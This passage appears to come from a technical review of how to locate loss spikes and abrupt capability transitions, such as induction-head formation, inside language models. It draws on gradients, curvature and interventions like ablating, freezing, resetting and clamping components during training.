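Emadi found a similar profile in two Post-LN runs that stopped improving early. Their gradient norms were at most 0.000007 in the first 34 layers and 0.04 in the last. But a third Post-LN run, which continued to learn, also had gradients about six to nine times larger in its final layers than in most earlier ones. Larger gradients in the final layers are therefore normal for this design, and only a much greater difference indicates failure.

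### Where the fault is and where the gradient shows it

Backpropagation multiplies the signal by the derivative of every later layer. A fault can therefore change the gradients of all the layers before it and leave its own gradient unchanged. Take a chain of three weights, a, b and c, with an input of 1 and an output of abc. Suppose all three weights are 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.1. Then c jumps to 10:

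| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient before | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient after | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Layer's output before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer's output after | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The gradients point to a and b, although only c has changed. In practice, the slope of the loss would also change, but that would multiply all three gradients by the same factor. The layer outputs identify the right weight, because c's layer is the first to receive a normal input and produce an abnormal output.

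In a real network, a weight matrix's gradient combines its input with the backward signal arriving at its output. Tian and Paquette derive a useful approximation:

average squared gradient norm ≈ average squared length of the input × average squared length of the backward signal

In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was mostly within 5%. So if a layer's gradient norm suddenly rises, one can check whether the layer's input grew, which points to an earlier layer, or the backward signal grew, which points to a later layer or to the loss itself.

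The most informative measurements at all three sites were also of activations: the standard deviation of the embeddings entering the first layer, the largest attention score in each head, and the rounding error in the output scores. These measurements can still mislead, because an abnormal vector in the residual stream reaches every later layer and normalization can hide its size.

The measurements also have to be taken before the optimizer applies an abnormal gradient, because that update may change weights throughout the model. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) examined the weight matrices of a chemistry model around a spike from which it did not recover. Immediately after the spike, the largest eigenvalues of the MLP matrices became much less varied, while those of the query, key and value matrices varied about as much as before. That could mean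 the spike began in the MLPs, or only that it damaged them most.

A spike will usually begin between saved checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, while half of the first-phase spikes on the path to the final model lasted four steps or fewer. But some spikes recur when training restarts. In one case, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next few steps. One could replay such a spike and record every layer's activations and gradients at each step.

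### Spikes without a single faulty layer

Some loss spikes may not come from any single part of the model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a network with two weights as the smallest model with a loss spike. If the curvature across this network's valley of minima exceeds the stability limit of gradient descent, each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last, and the loss rises. The unstable direction involves both weights, so the spike can't be traced to just one of them. The review considers it an open question whether spikes in large language models arise in this way.

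Tian and Paquette propose instead that spikes come from batch noise. They begin with a random-feature model, a linear regression on fixed random features of the data. Each batch pushes the weights slightly in a random direction. The effects of these pushes on the loss average out if many directions have similar curvature, but if a few directions are far more curved than the rest, the loss jumps whenever the accumulated noise points along them. In simulations, spikes appeared only when the curvature was this uneven and the learning rate was close to the point where training diverges.

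The researchers then modelled individual layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They caused spikes in the real model by raising Adam's β₂ setting from 0.95 to 0.999, which makes Adam update its estimate of each gradient's typical size more slowly. At step 21,000, they measured the activations, gradients and Hessian trace of six MLP matrices and used these measurements to simulate each matrix separately for 1,500 steps.

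The simulations of the spiking versions showed clear bumps in several layers, while the simulations of the normal version were smoother. The bumps came at different steps in different simulations, so the method predicts whether a training setup is prone to spikes but not when a spike will occur.

The method doesn't identify a single responsible layer either. The researchers also used each layer's gradient and curvature to estimate how much its actual movement since step 21,000 had changed the loss, holding the other layers fixed. When the real model's loss spiked, these estimates changed abruptly in several of the six layers at once. The gradient part of the estimates varied on a scale about 20 times larger than the curvature part. Modeling each layer separately could not explain this difference, and Tian and Paquette suggest that interactions between layers may explain it.

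## How can a proposed location be tested by intervening in training?

Gradients, curvature and activations can suggest that a transition depends on a particular head, but they can't confirm it. To test this, researchers have to change the head and see whether the transition still happens, and when. They can change it before, during or after training, depending on what they want to learn.

### Four interventions

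The two-weight network shows how the answers differ. Suppose a and b both start at 0.1, and gradient descent with tiny steps increases both to 1, where their product reaches its target of 1. Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Intervention on a | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate: set a to 0 after training | Does the finished network use a? | Loss rises from 0 to 0.5 |
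| Freeze: hold a at 0.1 from the start | Does a have to change? | The product reaches 0.5 at time 68 instead of 2.3 |
| Reset: return a to 0.1 after training | Did the change in a matter? | Loss rises from 0 to 0.405 |
| Reinitialize a at 0.1, then train only b | Can the rest compensate? | The product returns to 0.5 at time 59 |

Freezing weight a delays learning about 30-fold but doesn't prevent it, because weight b can grow to 10 instead of 1. A freezing experiment should therefore measure the delay as well as whether the ability eventually forms. Freezing b instead would give the same result, so the experiment shows that learning is faster when both weights can change, but not which one started the transition.

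Recovery time after a reinitialization also depends on which weights can train. If only a trains, the product returns to 0.5 at time 0.59, a hundred times sooner than if only b trains. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a test like the first case on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 30 layers. The researchers added noise to one layer, froze all the others, and counted the steps until the model recovered. This measures how easily a damaged layer relearns its role, not whether other layers can take over that role.

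In the same model, removing layer 11 raised perplexity by about 63,000%, while removing layer 17 lowered it slightly. The finished model depends on layer 11, but that does not show that layer 11 changed during any particular transition.

### Resetting layers in a trained network

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) compared two ways of undoing a layer's training in image classifiers. They either restored the layer's starting values or drew new random values from the same distribution. Neither set contains anything learned from the data, but the rest of the network had trained alongside a layer that began at the original values.

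In a digit classifier with three hidden layers, giving any one layer new random values reduced accuracy to chance, while restoring the values a layer had before training did serious damage only in the first layer. In ResNets, many blocks tolerated both changes, possibly because the direct path around each block carries most of the signal.

In the digit classifier, the distance a layer's weights had moved did not clearly predict the damage. A layer can therefore move far without that movement mattering to the finished network, which is a problem for any search that ranks layers by distance.

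Resetting one layer at a time also makes a network look more redundant than it is. Layers that tolerated a reset individually often failed when the researchers reset them together, although some groupings allowed them to reset about half of the layers at once. They also trained networks in which most residual blocks stayed at their random starting values, and others without those blocks. The error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were:

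| Network | Normal training | One block reset afterwards (average) | Most blocks frozen from the start | Same blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

ResNet50 performed worse with frozen random blocks than without the blocks, while ResNet152 performed clearly better with them. A frozen block still adds its output to the network, so freezing a block is not equivalent to removing it.

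*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (Zhou, Guliani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the resets on Conformers, which are speech-recognition transformers with added convolution layers. Each of three model sizes was trained five times. In larger models, more layers could be reset with little loss of accuracy, and the set of such layers varied less between runs. Early in training, these layers were scattered through the network, and important and unimportant layers became clearly separated only later. A reset test on the finished model may therefore be weak evidence about an early transition.

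One would test a transition by resetting a head to a checkpoint from just before it, rather than to the start of training. But Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that, in some ResNets, resetting a layer to its values after the first pass through the data did more damage than resetting it to its random starting values. On one dataset, the weights after that first pass were further from their starting values than the final weights were. The damage may therefore have come from a mismatch with the other layers, rather than from losing anything the layer had learned since.

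### Freezing parts of a transformer

In an early experiment, Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, trained translation models with some components frozen at random values. The experiment shows how well the rest of a transformer can compensate. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Frozen components | BLEU | Passes through the data |
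|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 19 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 23 |
| MLPs | 23.2 | 26 |
| Attention and MLPs | 4.4 | 25 |

Freezing both attention and the MLPs shows that each had been making up for the other when only one was frozen. Freezing one component at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that neither needs to learn much. Compensation was weaker in a smaller model, where freezing attention lowered the score from 23.9 to 20.5. A component's importance also depends on the task. Bogoychev found that embeddings were the least important component for translation but the most important for language modelling.

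### Supplying the previous token

Instead of preventing part of an induction circuit from forming, one can provide it in advance. Olsson and colleagues did this by changing how attention computes its keys. In their "smeared key" version, the key at position j also includes the key from the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, which lies between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the third position's key now contains some of the key for B. A head at the final B can match it, attend to the third position and copy C without a previous-token head.

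With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely show, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the two events alone, because the researchers changed one requirement of the circuit and the transition moved as they had predicted. It suggests that access to the previous token normally limits when the transition can happen. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence weaker for large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute to in-context learning.

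However, the experiment gives every head in the model access to the previous token, so it tests a step of the computation but does not locate that step in a particular head.

### Clamping one step at a time

Clamping holds part of a model's computation at a chosen value throughout training, while the rest learns normally. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* to find out which steps make the induction transition abrupt. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each. Every sequence showed two images with random labels and then repeated one of the images, and the model had to give its label. The model first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

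Removing the strongest second-layer head after training lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head in that layer had almost no effect. But the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Ablating one head at a time would therefore have missed most of the heads that could perform induction.

They then trained new models in which only one second-layer head was active from the start. Each of the eight heads learned the task alone, so no single head was necessary, but the transition came later than in the full model. The head that learned quickest alone was also the first to emerge in the full model, but the second to emerge there was the third slowest alone.

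To separate the steps of the circuit, Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head and supplied different steps in perfect form:

| Steps supplied | Steps left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | All others | Almost unchanged |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Matching and copying in the second layer | Sharper transition of about 75,000 iterations |
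| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

The transition became smooth only when one part remained to be learned. The researchers conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's previous-token computation, the second layer's QK matching, and the copying of the label. The three-scalar model, whose output is abc, behaves the same way. If a and b are fixed at 1, c approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

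Clamping also showed which part of the circuit caused a delay. Using more kinds of image slowed matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the transition in the full model. Slow copying can therefore delay the whole circuit, even though most theories predict that copying starts to develop first.

Smearing the keys made the transition earlier, but supplying previous-token attention (the second row of the table) hardly changed its timing. A head that attends to the previous token must still learn to copy that token, and the second layer must learn where in the residual stream to find the copy. Smeared keys skip both steps because they put the previous token directly into the key, which could explain the different results.

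### Why clamping needs new training runs

It takes less compute to use checkpoints from a normal run, replace the other steps with perfect versions, and measure the loss at each checkpoint. When Singh and colleagues did this, copying still seemed to improve abruptly, although it improved smoothly when they clamped the other steps during training. In a normal run, the gradient for copying depends on how well the other steps work, so the model learns copying faster once they work well. Perfecting those steps afterwards cannot change the gradients that the copying weights received.

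Clamping weights instead of activations can also mislead. The researchers fixed the first layer at the final weights of an earlier run and trained only the second. The second layer learned much faster when both runs had the same starting weights. When the starting weights differed, the fixed first layer still performed its task, but it wrote the result in different directions of the residual stream, which the second layer had to learn to read.

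Even a correct activation can interfere with learning. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed training severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. In another run, the model learned the task even with a second-layer head forced to attend only to the wrong label. It did so by raising the scores of both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. Final accuracy alone would not show that the model had found a different solution.

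### Training only the circuit

Researchers can also freeze everything except the suspected component. Muşat and colleagues trained only three of the 19 numbers in their item-label model and held the other 16 at zero. The circuit emerged slightly faster than in normal training.

This shows that the three numbers are sufficient and that the other 16 are not essential. It does not show how much learning would slow if one of the three stayed fixed. The researchers also identified the three by looking at a finished model, whereas a useful statistic would have to identify them in advance. The model has one head per layer, so there were no spare heads to compensate.

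### Changing the training data

One can also change the training data instead of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues did this in small Pythia models, using the texts that scored highest for influence on an induction head. Ignoring the gradients from these texts, up to 10% of the total, delayed or weakened induction heads, while repeating the texts made the heads form sooner.

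The heads reached similar final strengths either way, so the selected texts mainly affected the speed of the transition. Induction behaviour still grew when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts, so the selected texts were not essential. The timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted with that of the heads, which supports a causal link between the two.

The method is less useful for locating a transition within the network. Texts selected for one induction head also affected other induction heads, about ten times as strongly as they affected other kinds of heads. Some of the effect could also have passed through previous-token heads, which are not counted separately in the scores. The method uses curvature, through an approximate inverse Hessian for the chosen head, only to rank texts. Chen and colleagues chose the heads by their attention patterns.

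### What else changes when one freezes or resets a head

Freezing a head's weights doesn't freeze its behaviour, because earlier layers can still change what the head reads from the residual stream.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, shows the problem in fine-tuning. In an image classifier without residual connections, freezing a selected group of neurons preserved the model's old abilities much better than freezing a random group, but only when Aguilar cut the connections from trainable neurons into the group. With those connections in place, the selected group had no clear advantage and sometimes did worse. In a transformer, trainable components can still change a frozen head's input through the residual stream, so holding the head's behaviour constant requires clamping its attention pattern or output.

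The optimizer can also change weights that are meant to be frozen. AdamW applies weight decay and keeps a running average of past gradients, so a head's weights can keep moving after its gradient is set to zero. The researcher has to exclude those weights from the update. Freezing the head may still affect other heads through gradient clipping, because removing its gradient lowers the total norm and can let the rest of the model take larger steps.

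Resets also create a mismatch with Adam's stored averages, which still reflect gradients at the old weights. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, if a reset raises a weight's gradient from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight's step is about five times its normal size ten updates later. This happens because the average of squared gradients adjusts slowly. Clearing the averages avoids the mismatch but is also an intervention, so a suitable control would clear them for the same head without changing its weights.

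Finally, weights usually change in size during training, so resetting a head can change the strength of its output as well as its function. Some methods also rescale other layers. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes one that reinitializes the later layers of an image classifier, rescales the earlier layers to their original norm, and inserts a normalization layer between them. If training then improves, any of the three changes could be responsible.

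### A protocol for heads chosen by curvature

None of the studies cited here used curvature to choose heads before a transition, froze them, and compared the resulting delay with the delay from freezing random heads. In the closest experiment, Aguilar froze all the attention weights and about a third of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model, while the model learned new facts. Accuracy on the worst of three older tasks was 51% when Aguilar chose the MLP weights by their squared gradients, and 43% when the choice was random. Squared gradients can thus identify weights worth protecting. But this experiment used the empirical Fisher rather than the Hessian, selected individual MLP weights rather than heads, and measured forgetting rather than when an ability forms.

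A direct test could use a small language model in which the induction transition is easy to detect:

1. Train the model normally once to find when induction appears, and save a checkpoint well before that point. The circuit's weights can start to change thousands of steps before its attention patterns do, so a late checkpoint may already contain much of the circuit.
2. At that checkpoint, rank the heads in each layer by a statistic chosen in advance, such as the geometric mean of the query and key traces. Select the top two heads in one layer.
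3. Draw four other pairs at random from the same layer. Don't exclude heads known to perform induction later, because a random guess could have included them too.
4. From the checkpoint, start one run with nothing frozen and one run for each pair, with that pair's weights frozen. Use the same data in the same order.
5. Record when each run reaches half of the normal run's final accuracy on repeated random sequences. This measures the whole model, so it allows for other heads taking over. Count a run that never gets there as having the longest delay.
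6. Repeat everything with new starting weights, and select the heads again each time.

If the statistic is no better than chance, the selected pair has a one in five chance of causing the longest delay with any given set of starting weights, and a 1 in 125 (0.8%) chance of doing so for three sets in a row. The test needs 18 runs after the checkpoints. A full run of the model that Singh and colleagues used took about seven minutes on a laptop, so the test would take roughly two hours at that scale.

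Freezing QK and VO weights in separate runs would show which part of the head has to change. Repeating the test from later checkpoints would show when that part has changed enough, because freezing the head should then no longer delay the transition. Previous-token heads need a separate test in an earlier layer.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the statistic may have picked the wrong heads or other heads may have replaced the right ones. One could distinguish these cases by freezing every head in the layer except the selected pair, then comparing the result with runs in which only a random pair can train. If the selected pair learns induction sooner, the statistic has identified heads with an early advantage, even though the model can learn induction without them. In the single-head runs by Singh and colleagues, the time of the transition depended on which head was active,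 which suggests that heads differ in how soon they can learn induction.
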